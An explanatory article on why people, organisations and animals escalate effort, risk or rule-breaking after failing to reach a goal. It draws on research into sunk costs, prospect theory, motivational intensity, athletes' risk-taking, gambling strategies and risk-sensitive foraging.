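# Escalation after repeated failure: why actors who fall short of a goal try harder, and when it makes things worse

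## What it means to escalate after failure

Escalation after failure means missing a goal and then trying again with more money, effort, risk or rule-breaking than before. The actor may be a person, a company, a state or an AI agent. Much of the research concerns spending and treats escalation as a mistake. It often is, but it can also be the actor's best available option, and it can benefit the actor while harming everyone else.

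Suppose a research team must score at least 100 on its funder's annual test to keep its funding, but expects to score 80 at its current level of performance. The score of 100 is the team's success threshold, the result below which an attempt counts as a failure. The shortfall is the gap between the success threshold and the actual or expected result, which here is 20 points. The threshold is sharp, so the team would lose its funding with a 99 as well as with a 60. It has roughly six ways to respond.

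| Response | What the team does | What it counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Quit | Stops work and gives up the funding | Neither persistence nor escalation |
| Lower the target | Applies to a smaller funder that accepts a 75 | Neither persistence nor escalation |
| Repeat | Tries again with the same staff, budget and method | Persistence |
| Spend more | Hires people and works longer hours on the same method | Escalation (more resources) |
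| Gamble | Switches to an untried method that will probably score below 80 but might reach 100 | Escalation (more risk) |
| Cheat | Gets hold of the test questions beforehand | Escalation (more rule-breaking) |

Persistence means making another attempt of the same kind and size after a failure. Spending more, gambling and cheating are forms of escalation, and they don't always occur together. A team can gamble without spending more, and cheating often costs less than honest work. Evidence about one form is therefore weak evidence about another. For example, an experiment in which people put more money into a failing product doesn't measure how many of them would have falsified its sales figures.

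The most common phrase in the research literature, escalation of commitment, covers different cases. It means putting more resources into a chosen course of action after evidence that it is failing. That includes the team that spends more and the team that merely repeats its attempt, since repeating also costs money, but not the team that abandons its method for a gamble. Kelly and Milkman, in their encyclopedia entry *Escalation of Commitment*, use the phrase only for cases where objective evidence shows that continuing is unwise, though they grant that in many situations the best course is to put more into a failing investment. The drawback of this narrower sense is that it makes every case unwise by definition, whereas the wider sense leaves open whether a particular case was wise.

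In military and everyday speech, escalation usually means that a conflict grows in severity or scale. This can happen without any prior failure. For example, a state that is winning may widen a war, and two neighbours may go from complaints to lawsuits. Conflict escalation overlaps with escalation after failure in contests, where a rival's position sets the target and being behind is itself a shortfall.

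Two works from the 1970s are the usual starting points for research on escalation. Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, described an auction in which the second-highest bidder also has to pay. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, had 240 business students act as investors and argued that bad results can lead people to commit more money. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for this claim. The escalation Staw described requires only an earlier decision, not a rival as in Shubik's auction.

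### The loop from one attempt to the next

Repeated failure has a circular structure, and it helps to separate the steps:

1. Goal. Someone sets a success threshold, in this case the funder's 100.
2. Attempt. The team spends money and effort and produces a result.
3. Measured shortfall. The team compares its score with the threshold and finds a gap of 20.
4. Interpretation. The team decides why it fell short: bad luck, too little effort, the wrong method, or a threshold beyond its reach.
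5. Response. The team quits, lowers the target, repeats, spends more, gambles or cheats.
6. Effect on the next attempt. The response changes what the team has left and how well it can do next time. It may also change the threshold, or the accuracy of the measurement.

The same score of 80 can support any of the responses, depending on how the team interprets it. The team has reason to repeat the attempt if it had bad luck, to spend more if it made too little effort, and to quit if the threshold is out of reach. How far one score should change the team's mind depends on what the team already knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, give the example of a deck of cards. Someone who does not know the proportion of red cards can learn about it by drawing a few, but someone who knows that the deck is an ordinary one, and puts each card back, learns nothing by drawing.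 Similarly, a team with an untried method should learn a lot from a single 80, while a team that has used its method for years, and knows that its scores swing by 25 points from test to test, should learn little.

The loop can correct itself when the result is clear and the actor has something to compare it with. *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment* reports a laboratory experiment in which subjects had several chances to allocate money to marketing a software product. At first, some received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback, and half of each group also received a standard by which to judge it. Then everyone's results turned bad. Subjects who had started with ambiguous feedback escalated their allocations, while those who had started with clear feedback did not, and having a standard weakened the effect. The stakes in a laboratory exercise are lower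 than in a failing programme with jobs attached to it, so the size of the effect may not transfer. The direction still makes sense, because people who cannot tell whether they are failing have little reason to stop.

Correction can also come later in the loop, when the response deals with the actual cause. If a faulty instrument causes the team's 20-point shortfall and the team spends the extra money on a new one, escalation works, closing the shortfall and ending the loop.

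The loop reinforces itself when a response makes the next shortfall larger or harder to see. A team that pays for one big push out of its maintenance budget starts the next attempt with worse equipment. A team that cheats raises its score but can no longer tell from it whether its honest level has risen from 80 to 85 or slipped to 70. People can also misread evidence in a self-reinforcing way, because each new investment gives them more to defend. Kelly and Milkman describe how people who have committed to a choice notice and overweight the evidence in its favour, and how they are more likely to invest further after a setback they can blame on an outside event, such as an economic downturn.

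Escalation can happen without anyone making a mistake. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, built a system dynamics model (a simulation of quantities that feed back on one another over time) of how decision makers recommit resources to a project. In the model, investment continued past the point where benefits equal costs, which the paper calls escalation, without any decision error. This shows that feedback alone can produce escalation, but the model doesn't estimate how many real projects overspent because of feedback and how many because of bad judgement.

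### Whether a further attempt is worth making

Economists have a standard test for a further attempt: its expected future benefit should exceed its expected future cost, where "expected" means weighted by probability. Call the chance of success *p*, the value of success *V*, and the cost of the attempt itself *C*. Failure may also do damage beyond that cost; call this *L*. The attempt is worth making if

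*pV* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*L*

Suppose the funding is worth £400,000 to the team and another attempt costs £50,000. If failure costs nothing more, the attempt is worth making when its chance of success is above 12.5%. If failure would also cost the team £100,000, say because the funder would reclaim part of an earlier grant, the chance must be above 30%.

The calculation leaves out the money the team has already spent because it is a sunk cost, a past cost that no present choice can recover. *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) illustrates the idea with a story adapted from the economist Richard Thaler. A man wins a ticket to a football game and persuades a friend to buy one for $12. When a blizzard begins, the winner decides that sitting in the snow would be worse than missing the game, and stays home. His friend wants to go so that he doesn't waste the $12. But the $12 is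 gone whether he goes or not, so if the game isn't worth the blizzard to him, he should stay home too.

Past spending drops out of the test, but what it produced still counts. Suppose the team has spent £90,000 of a £100,000 budget on a piece of apparatus that will be worth £40,000 when complete and nothing before then. The project was a mistake, but the team should still finish it, because the last £10,000 buys £40,000 of value. Past results also matter, because they are evidence about *p*. A team that has failed four times with one method may well have good reason to stop, because those failures are evidence that a fifth attempt would fail too, regardless of what the first four cost.

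Kelly and Milkman advise ignoring sunk costs and choosing the alternative with the highest payoff from now on. A further attempt that would pay for itself can still be the wrong choice if the same £50,000 would do more elsewhere.

### Three senses of "worse off"

The claim that escalation leaves people worse off can mean several things, and an argument for one meaning often doesn't support another.

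Saying that escalation made things worse can mean that another attempt was worse in expectation than stopping. If a team spends £50,000 on an attempt with a 5% chance of winning £400,000, the expected benefit is £20,000, so the team should expect to lose £30,000. In the ordinary sense, that is a bad decision even if the team gets lucky.

It can also mean that the actor accepted a worse result on failure in exchange for a better chance of success. Suppose the team's gamble scores 40 when it fails, where the old method would have scored 80. If only the funding matters, 40 and 80 are equally useless, and the gamble can be a good choice for the team even though it lowers the average score. If an 80 would have impressed another funder, then *L* is large and the test may come out against the gamble. People who rely on the team's work may also care a great deal about the difference, but the team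 can leave them out of its calculation entirely.

In the remaining sense, several actors each do what is sensible for themselves, and together they harm everyone. Suppose the funder drops the fixed threshold and keeps the best five of ten teams. A team that expects to come sixth gains by working longer hours. If all ten teams do the same, the same five keep their funding and every team has worked longer. *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Theory of Social Traps* (Costanza, 1984) reviews a literature on situations of roughly this kind. It describes a social trap as one in which people act against their own interest through decisions that appear rational to them. Two types in the taxonomy it reports fit the ten teams well. In an externality trap, the actions of others change an actor's costs and benefits, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In a collective trap, the costs and benefits that individuals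 perceive differ from those of the group, as when herders overgraze a common pasture.

Costanza's category is wider than the case of the ten teams because it includes traps for a lone actor, such as a choice whose harm arrives long after its benefit. He also says that people in a trap are rational enough to get into it but not rational enough to see it. That is true of some traps, but people can understand a contest fully and still be stuck in it, because a team that eases off alone drops out of the top five.

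### Bad endings and bad decisions

If the attempt that needed a 30% chance of success actually has a 40% chance, its expected benefit is £160,000 and its expected cost is £110,000, so the team is right to go ahead. The attempt will still fail six times in ten, and each time the team will seem to have wasted more money on a failing project.

Observers find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart bypass that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of the people who have it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although the stated odds were the same. Across all the matched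 cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points. The sample was small, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people online and found a larger effect. They showed the successes and the failures to different people, so no one had an earlier answer to stay consistent with. The effect appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

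Outcomes are some evidence of whether a decision was good. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge often doesn't know what the decision maker knew, and that someone who knows only that a decision ended in disaster can reasonably start by guessing that it was a bad one. They add that people don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. This habit skews which cases of escalation become famous. People cite a waterway or a war that used up money and failed as an example of escalation, but when a project overspends just as recklessly and succeeds, they call it determination.

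A run of failures is stronger evidence than a single failure that the chance of success was overestimated. If each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen about six times in a thousand, so a team that has failed ten times should doubt the 40% estimate.

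## How failure changes effort and the appetite for risk

Missing a goal can make people try harder, and it can also make them more willing to take risks. Psychologists have mostly studied these reactions in separate experiments. They measure effort by things like grip strength, blood pressure or how often a rat presses a lever, and appetite for risk by the bets people accept.

### When a reward stops coming

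In behavioural psychology, extinction means withholding a reward that a behaviour used to earn. For example, parents may stop responding to screaming that used to get their attention. The screaming usually fades, but it may get worse first. Psychologists call this temporary rise an extinction burst.

Bursts are less common than clinicians once assumed. Lerman and Iwata (1995), in *Prevalence of the extinction burst and its attenuation during treatment*, analysed 113 extinction data sets and found a burst in 24% of them. The figure was 36% where extinction was the only treatment and 12% where therapists combined it with another procedure, such as rewarding a different behaviour. The difference fits the idea that people try harder at something that has stopped working when they have no alternative, but the cases may also have differed in other ways.

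Lerman and Iwata counted an extinction burst only if the behaviour in at least one of the first three treatment sessions exceeded its level in each of the last five sessions before treatment. Briggs and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of resurgence of destructive behavior when thinning reinforcement schedules*, suggest that bursts may look uncommon partly because this criterion is so strict. A child who already screams for most of a session can't scream much more. Fisher, Greer and colleagues (2022), in *Basic and applied research on extinction bursts*, call the earlier prevalence estimates "highly disparate".

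Whether a burst appears can depend on how it is measured. Alessandri and Lattal (2025), in *Response‐force changes early in extinction with and without a changing force criterion*, had 15 students press a force sensor with their thumb to earn points worth one cent each, then stopped the points for five minutes. During those five minutes, only five students exceeded the hardest press they had made while earning points, and one of them did so near the end. But in all three groups of participants, peak force was higher in the first minute without points than in the last minute with them. Overall, the students made fewer presses of the required force once the points stopped.

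Researchers still disagree about why responses can become more frequent when rewards stop. The traditional explanation is that frustration makes the animal or person more vigorous. Another is that a rat fed after every lever press spends much of its time eating, so when the food stops it has more time to press. In that case, the rat presses more often without trying any harder.

Learning also affects escalation. In *Shaping the extinction burst* (2026), experimenters gave 20 rats three food pellets for each response, then cut off the food several times. If a burst of responses brought the food back, the rats kept producing bursts in later rounds, but otherwise the bursts died out. So parents who give in after ten minutes of screaming may be teaching the child to scream that long.

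### Effort rises with difficulty until success looks out of reach

A burst is a reaction to losing a reward. People also adjust their effort to how hard a task looks before they start, and failure can change how hard it looks. *The Intensity of Motivation* (Brehm and Self, 1989) set out what psychologists now call motivational intensity theory. The theory assumes that people conserve energy, so they put in only as much effort as a task needs, however much they want the result. For example, a person picking up a pencil wouldn't strain even if a million pounds depended on it.

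There is a ceiling on how much effort a person will make, which Brehm and Self call potential motivation. It is the product of the person's need, the value of the outcome and the perceived probability that the behaviour will bring about the outcome if properly carried out. Ability sets another limit. If *d* is the effort a task requires, *M* is potential motivation and *A* is the most the person is able to do, the theory amounts to this:

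effort = *d* if *d* is no greater than *M* or *A*, and otherwise roughly zero

Higher stakes raise the difficulty at which people give up, but they don't make people work harder at an easy task. When a task is beyond people's ability, the stakes make no difference. Brehm and Self give the example of jumping 20 feet into the air, which people don't try to do however useful it would be.

Several experiments show effort rising as a task gets harder, then falling when success seems impossible. Wright and colleagues (1986) promised students a choice of pens if they could memorise a list of three-letter nonsense syllables in two minutes. The list had 2, 6 or 20 syllables, and the experimenters told the group with 20 that most people found the task impossible. Just before the start, systolic blood pressure, a common measure of effort, had risen most in the group with six. Heart rate and diastolic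 pressure showed no effect. Obrist and colleagues (1978) had people release a key quickly after a tone to avoid an electric shock. Heart rate and systolic pressure rose more over the trials in people who had to keep beating their own speed than in people with an easy time limit or one they almost never met.

The difference between easy and hard tasks did not appear in every experiment. When Light and Obrist (1983) repeated the reaction-time task with money instead of shocks, the easy and hard versions produced similar blood pressure. About half the people given the easy version said they tried their hardest throughout, although they didn't need to.

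Gendolla (2025), in *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort*, counts more than 150 published studies of the heart and circulation that support the theory's basic predictions. But a drop in blood pressure doesn't show that someone has stopped trying. Stanek and Richter (2016), in *Evidence against the primacy of energy conservation*, measured effort more directly, by how hard people squeezed a handgrip. In their first experiment, 15 women made ten squeezes with a target of 100 newtons and ten with a target of 500, in random order. The strongest could manage only about 298. Their average peak force was 135 newtons when the target was 100, which was more than they needed, and 76 when it was 500. So effort fell when success was impossible, but not to zero, even after repeated failures and with the target on the screen before every squeeze.

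The women varied a lot around the average of 76 newtons. The standard errors imply that they differed about twice as much on the impossible target as on the easy one, so some probably came close to giving up while others kept squeezing hard. A two-second squeeze is also little trouble, and volunteers may feel that they ought to do something. People might give up more completely if each attempt took a month's work. But Stanek and Richter also pooled earlier studies and found no support in them for complete disengagement, so the evidence better supports a large drop in effort.

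### Resistance first, helplessness later

Most of these experiments set the difficulty in advance, whereas someone who keeps failing has to discover it. Wortman and Brehm (1975) offered an account of that process in *Responses to Uncontrollable Outcomes*, where they tried to reconcile two theories that seemed to contradict each other. Reactance theory holds that people who lose control over something fight to get it back. Learned helplessness theory holds that once people find that nothing they do makes a difference, they stop trying, sometimes even in new situations where their actions would work.

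Wortman and Brehm proposed that people who expect to be in control respond to repeated failure first by trying harder and then by giving up. They treat the first failures as a threat and become angry and more determined. As failures accumulate, their expectation of control weakens, and once it is gone they become passive. Both reactions should be stronger when the outcome is more important. People who never expected to be in control should become helpless sooner, without resisting first.

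Combined with Brehm and Self's theory, this predicts how effort changes over a run of failures. Each failure makes the task seem harder, so people try harder. It also makes them less confident that effort will bring success, which reduces the most effort they consider worthwhile. Eventually the task seems to require more than that, and their effort collapses. The research team that scores 80 and needs 100 might add evening work after one failed test and weekends after another, then barely prepare for the next. An observer who saw only the first two tests would expect the team to work harder still.

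How soon effort collapses should depend on the stakes and on how confident the actor was initially. Mood also matters. Gendolla reports that people in a sad mood put more effort than happy people into easy tasks, because the tasks feel harder, but give up sooner on difficult ones. If failure makes people sad, it could also make them give up sooner on difficult tasks.

Effort can also stay high because the difficulty of a task never becomes clear. Gendolla notes that when people can't tell how hard a task is, the importance of success may determine their effort directly. That would help explain why subjects in the software-marketing experiment who started with ambiguous feedback later increased their spending, although spending money isn't the same as making an effort.

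Each half of this pattern has better evidence than the whole of it in one person. In an experiment that Brehm and Self describe, Elliott (1969) paid people for telling tones apart and let them discover the difficulty as they went. Heart rate rose over the trials when the task was moderately hard and fell when it was very hard. That fits the theory, but the experiment compared different groups, so it doesn't show the same people first trying harder and then giving up.

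### Why someone who is behind may take a bad bet

Trying harder at the same task is different from switching to a riskier one. The best-known explanation of why losses affect the appetite for risk is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. On this theory, people judge a result by how far it lies above or below a reference point. A common version of the value of a result *x*, with reference point *r*, is:

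*v*(*x*) = (*x* − *r*)^α if *x* is at or above *r*

*v*(*x*) = −λ(*r* − *x*)^α if *x* is below *r*

The exponent α is below 1, so each further pound matters less than the one before. Losing another £10 when already £50 down hurts less than losing the first £10. The loss weight λ is above 1, so a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated α at 0.88 and λ at 2.25.

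Suppose someone is £50 below her reference point and can either stay there or take a fair bet that wins or loses £50. Staying is worth −2.25 × 50^0.88, or about −70. Winning would return her to the reference point, which is worth 0, and losing would leave her £100 down, which is worth about −129. The bet's average value is therefore about −65, which is better than −70, so she takes it. At the reference point she would refuse the same bet, because winning is worth about 31 and losing about −70, for an average of about −20, while staying is worth 0.

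| Distance below the reference point | Value of staying | Value of a fair bet of ±£50 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | −19.5 | Refuse |
| £10 | −17.1 | −28.5 | Refuse |
| £50 | −70.4 | −64.7 | Bet |
| £200 | −238.3 | −237.5 | Bet, but barely |

Someone who is behind is most tempted by bets that would just close the gap. If she is £10 down, she would accept a fair bet of £10 but refuse the £50 bet, because most of the winnings would fall above the reference point, where extra money is worth less to her than the losses she risks. If she is £200 down, she hardly cares whether she takes the £50 bet, because a win would still leave her with most of the loss.

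The person who is £50 down would still find the £50 bet attractive at somewhat unfavourable odds, until her chance of winning fell to about 46%, where she would lose about £4 on average. Taking the bet at such odds is a desperate gamble, a risky choice with a worse average result but a better chance of reaching the threshold. Here the attraction comes entirely from how she feels about losses. If she had to repay a £50 debt that evening or lose her house, a much worse bet could make sense, because keeping the house would depend on reaching £50.

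The calculation leaves out the part of prospect theory that says people give some probabilities too much weight and others too little. Including it, using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, doesn't change her choice at £50 down or at the reference point. But those estimates are medians from one experiment, and the weights vary from person to person.

### Goals as reference points

A reference point is often what a person already has, but it can also be a goal. *Goals as Reference Points* (Heath, Larrick and Wu, 1999) tested this with short stories. In some, two people had done the same number of sit-ups but had different goals, and readers judged how each would feel and who would work harder to do a few more. Readers tended to treat falling short of a goal as a loss, even though the person had lost nothing. They also expected more effort from someone just short of a goal than from someone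 who had passed it. However, this method measures what readers expect of other people, who may behave differently.

Studies of athletes give some evidence that targets affect performance. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (Nishihata and Otani, 2024) cites studies in which marathon runners adjusted their effort to meet target times, and another in which golfers were less accurate with shots that would put them ahead of par, the standard number of strokes for a hole. A stroke counts the same towards the final score either way, so the golfers seem to have cared about par for its own sake.

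The value function and Brehm and Self's motivational intensity theory can give opposite predictions about effort. If a shortfall grows from 10 points to 20 and success still looks possible, motivational intensity theory predicts more effort, because the task has become harder. The value function predicts less, because each point of progress matters less further from the goal. Which prediction is right probably depends on whether partial progress counts. If only reaching the target brings a reward, people have to match their effort to the whole distance, but if every step brings some satisfaction, the last steps before the goal are the most motivating.

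### Winning it all back

The value function places someone who has just lost money below the reference point. But people can also accept the loss and treat their current position as the new reference point, which leaves them nothing to win back. Thaler and Johnson (1990), in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even*, showed how much this affects willingness to gamble. An even chance of winning or losing $9 was accepted by 70% of people when they had just won $30, but by only 40% when they had just lost $30. Taken literally, the value function predicts that people who are $30 down should narrowly prefer the bet.

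People usually become cautious after a loss, but many will take a risk that could bring them back to where they started. This is called the break-even effect. Thaler and Johnson gave people who had lost $30 a choice between a certain $10 and a one-in-three chance of winning $30. Both options are worth $10 on average, but 60% chose the gamble.

Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, found that how much risk people take after a loss also depends on whether they have paid it. Participants made a series of investments, each with a one-in-six chance of paying seven times the stake and otherwise paying nothing. After three rounds, some of those who had lost had to hand over the money, while others carried on with a paper loss, one they had not yet paid. In the next round, people with paper losses took more risk, while those who had paid took less. Imas argues that people treat a loss as final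 once they have paid it, but see a paper loss as one that a win could still cancel.

The stakes here were small, but a similar pattern appears with large ones. Post and colleagues (2008) studied *Deal or No Deal*, a television show whose contestants repeatedly choose between taking a guaranteed sum and continuing to play with boxes that contain unknown amounts. Contestants whose prospects had collapsed through bad luck became more willing to continue. So did contestants who had been unusually lucky, which suggests that changes in fortune, good or bad, can make people less cautious.

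### What athletes do when they are behind

Sport lets researchers observe people choosing risks for prizes they care about. Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt, and a heavier weight offers a better rank but a smaller chance of success. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied results from the Olympic Games and the world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Lifters just behind the leaders took the biggest risks, and those in front or far behind took smaller ones. This resembles the pattern in the table above, where a bet is most attractive when it would just close the gap. Lifters also did worse than expected when near the top, although they had the most to gain there.

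Nishihata and Otani studied bench-press competition records, including more than 175,000 from lifters who used no supportive equipment. Each lifter gets three attempts and generally can't reduce a weight after announcing it. Success rates in this group fell from 86% on the first attempt to 72% on the second and 40% on the third, as the weights rose. Pressure from the rivals ranked just above or just below led lifters to choose heavier weights. They succeeded slightly more often when defending their rank against someone below, but less often when trying to overtake someone above, especially on the third attempt. In simulated competitions without this pressure, many lifters chose lighter weights and still succeeded less often, while some did better.

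Neither study can show that prospect theory is the reason. A lifter in fourth place who wants a medal has to lift more than the third-placed lifter, whatever he feels about losses. Nishihata and Otani also assume, rather than measure, that a lifter's current rank is the reference point. They cite a laboratory experiment by Schwerter (2024) that avoids part of this problem. Its participants chose between gambles after learning how much another person would earn, and they took more risk when the other person earned more. The other person's earnings were fixed in advance, so there was no contest to win, and the comparison itself seems to have mattered.

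The well-known claim that being slightly behind motivates basketball players to try harder is much weaker. Berger and Pope (2011) made it in *Can Losing Lead to Winning?* after analysing more than 18,000 professional games. Teams one point behind at half-time won more often than teams one point ahead, and about six percentage points more often than expected from their position.

Klein Teeselink, van den Assem and van Dolder (2023), in *Does Losing Lead to Winning?*, repeated the test with more basketball data and with Australian football, American football and rugby. They found the effect only in professional men's basketball during the period Berger and Pope had studied, and found no effect when they combined all the sports. A small effect could still exist, and a team might try harder without winning more often, since its opponents can respond. But Berger and Pope's half-time result isn't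 good evidence that narrow failure improves performance.

### Cheating when the goal is close

People who fall short can also lie about the result. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, asked students to make words from sets of letters over several rounds. The students checked and scored their own work, and the researchers could later compare those scores with the words they had written. The researchers asked some students only to do their best and gave others a specific goal for each round, with or without a cash reward for meeting it.

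Students who missed a specific goal were more likely to overstate their results than those who were simply doing their best, even when meeting the goal earned no money. The link between having a goal and cheating was particularly strong among students who narrowly missed it.

The value function could explain this, because the last few points before a goal are worth the most. But someone who narrowly misses also needs to tell only a small lie, which is easier to excuse and harder to detect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both predict that false scores will cluster at or just above the success threshold. A funder with a pass mark of 100 should therefore be more suspicious of a cluster of scores at 100 and 101 than of a single score of 130.

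## Why a fixed threshold can make a long gamble the best choice

The woman who was £50 down took a slightly unfavourable bet because of how she felt about losses. An actor without such feelings or any other bias may take a much worse bet if all that matters is reaching a threshold.

Suppose the research team's possible scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with average μ and standard deviation σ. The standard deviation measures spread: about two-thirds of scores fall within one standard deviation of the average. The team's chance of reaching a threshold *T* is then

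P(success) = 1 − Φ((*T* − μ)/σ)

The fraction (*T* − μ)/σ is the expected shortfall divided by the spread. Φ converts it into the chance of missing the threshold, so a smaller fraction means a better chance of success. The team can shrink the fraction by raising its average or by making its scores vary more.

| | Old method | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 80 | 70 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 10 | 30 |
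| Expected shortfall divided by spread | 2 | 1 |
| Chance of reaching 100 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Chance of ending below 40 | about 0.003% | 15.9% |

The gamble lowers the average by 10 points and makes success seven times as likely. It also makes a score below 40 about 5,000 times as likely, but that is no worse for the team than a narrow miss if only the funding matters. With the funding worth £400,000, as before, the old method brings an expected benefit of about £9,000 and the gamble about £63,000. An attempt costs £50,000, so repeating the old method loses money on average, while gambling is better than quitting.

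Lim, Wittek and Parkinson (2015), in *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity*, work out when spread helps. They have in mind a bird trying to survive a winter night, but the mathematics is the same for any threshold. If the average stays fixed, the chance of success changes with the spread at the rate

d*P*/dσ = φ((*T* − μ)/σ) × (*T* − μ)/σ²

where φ is the height of the bell curve, which is always positive. The sign therefore depends only on *T* − μ. More spread helps if the expected result is below the threshold and hurts if it is above. A team that expected to score 110 would cut its chance of success from 84% to 63% by raising its spread from 10 to 30.

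A team that averages below 100 has a less than even chance of success, however widely its scores vary. But a wider spread can make up for a large drop in the average. With a spread of 30, the gamble would be more likely to succeed than the old method at any average above 40.

### Why bad odds favour large bets

The formula covers a single attempt, but an actor who can make a series of bets also has to decide how much to stake on each. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied a gambler who needs a fixed sum and can only make even-money bets that she loses more often than she wins. In 1965 they published a proof that her best strategy is bold play, which means staking everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're In a Hurry*, write the stake as min(*x*, *N* − *x*), where *x* is what she has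 and *N* is her target.

Suppose she has 20 units, needs 100 and has a 45% chance of winning each bet. She stakes all 20, and if she wins she stakes all 40. If she wins again she has 80, and she stakes only the 20 she still needs. If she loses that bet she has 60 left and stakes 40, and if she loses again she is back at 20. This way she reaches 100 about 15% of the time. If she bets one unit at a time instead, she reaches it about once in ten million attempts.

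Small bets do so badly because she makes so many of them. At these odds she loses, on average, a tenth of what she stakes. With bold play she stakes about 50 units on average, and so loses about 5. With single units she makes about 200 bets before the game ends, and loses almost all of her 20. If the bets were fair, she would have a 20% chance of reaching the target whatever their size, as long as she kept playing until she had 100 units or none.

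Bold play still turns 20 units into an average of 15, so someone who values every unit equally should not bet.

Small bets work better than bold play when the odds favor the gambler. Ekhad and Zeilberger consider a gambler who has 100 dollars, wants 200 and wins 60% of her bets. Bold play means staking all her money on one bet, which gives her a 60% chance of reaching her target. If she instead stakes about a tenth of her money each time, her chance rises to 99.99%, and the game takes an average of 45 bets. Staking one dollar at a time would take an average of 500. So an actor with a real edge should make many small attempts, and staking everything on a few makes sense only for an actor with poor odds and a fixed target.

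The result also assumes that the odds stay the same however much money the gambler has. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* cites a proof by Dubins that bold play may not be best when the chance of winning depends on how much she has. Research projects usually differ from roulette in this way, because a team with more money left can run a better experiment. A team can also learn from a small attempt.

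### Doubling after losses

In a well-known betting system, the gambler stakes one unit and doubles the stake after every loss. Whenever she wins, she recovers her losses and gains one unit. After ten straight losses, though, she has lost 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 units. To continue, she would have to stake another 1,024, and winning that bet would still leave her only one unit ahead.

With fair bets, ten straight losses happen on average once in 1,024 tries, and the money lost on that try exactly cancels the small gains from the others. With a 45% chance of winning each bet, ten straight losses happen about once in 395 tries, and a gambler who stops after the tenth loss loses an average of 1.6 units per try. No betting system can give someone with limited money an average profit from unfavourable bets.

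Doubling is bold play for a gambler who is very close to her target. If she has 1,023 units and needs 1,024, she stakes 1, then 2, then 4, and so on until she wins or runs out. She succeeds more than 99.7% of the time. Doubling is the right strategy if that last unit will save her house, but if it is worth no more than any other unit, she is risking 1,023 units to win one at bad odds. An observer who watches her lose nine times in a row while raising her stake from 1 to 256 can't tell whether the last unit is worth that much to her.

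Under this system, a small shortfall can also lead to a large escalation even though the goal stays the same. Each loss adds to the amount she has to win back, so the stake needed to close the gap keeps growing.

### What the argument needs

A long gamble can be the best choice when the payoff jumps at the threshold, the actor's losses are limited or fall on someone else, and a bad result would not destroy a later opportunity. If any of these conditions is missing, the old method or quitting may be better, even with the same numbers.

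If funding rises steadily with the score, the method with the higher average score brings in more money on average. At £4,000 for every point, instead of £400,000 for reaching 100, the old method would bring in £320,000 on average and the gamble £280,000. Adding a second, lower threshold can also make the old method the better choice. Suppose a team that misses 100 can still get £200,000 from the smaller funder that accepts a 75. The gamble cuts the chance of scoring at least 75 from 69% to 43%, and its expected income is about £119,000, against £143,000 for the old method.

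If there is no limit on the loss, very low scores matter too. Suppose the funder would reclaim £100,000 of an earlier grant if the team scored below 40. The gamble ends below 40 almost one time in six, so the risk of repayment adds about £16,000 to its expected cost and turns an average gain of £13,000 into a loss of about £2,000. Quitting is now the team's better choice. But if its university had to repay the money instead, the team would still gain on average by gambling.

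A second chance discourages gambling only if a bad result now could take it away. Suppose any team that scores at least 60 can take the test again next year, with better equipment and a 50% chance of passing. The old method almost always keeps the team above 60, so it gives the team a 50% chance of passing in one year or the other. The gamble gives it only a 39% chance, because the team often scores too low to return. If every team could return regardless of its score, the gamble would again be better, at 58% to 51%.

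### Hungry animals

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour helps animals survive and breed, applied this argument to foraging. A small bird in winter has to store enough energy by dusk to live through the night. Suppose it needs 12 units, and it can feed at a place that always provides 10 or at one that provides either 5 or 15 with equal probability. It will certainly die if it feeds at the steady place, but it has an even chance of surviving if it feeds at the variable one. If it needs only 8 units, it will survive at the steady place but still has only an even chance at the variable one.

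Stephens formalised this in 1981 as the energy-budget rule, which predicts that an animal will prefer variable food when it expects to get less than it needs and steady food otherwise. An experiment by Caraco and colleagues had suggested the idea a year earlier. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* describes the experiment, which let yellow-eyed juncos, a kind of small bird, choose between a feeder with a constant number of seeds and one with a varying number but the same average. Birds short of energy preferred the varying feeder, and well-supplied birds preferred the constant one. *Intersection of effort and risk* cites further support, including juncos that switched to variable food when the temperature fell.

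Later experiments have supported the rule less well. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, cite a review in which only 10 of 35 studies that manipulated animals' energy budgets found the predicted switch. Some experiments found a shift in the opposite direction. In *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, well-fed mice were indifferent to risk, while hungry or thirsty mice avoided it. *Risk preferences depend on environmental richness in rats performing a patch-foraging task* (2025) reports a partial shift in the predicted direction. Rats avoided risky feeding places when food was a short trip away, but when the trip was long they became indifferent to risk rather than seeking it.

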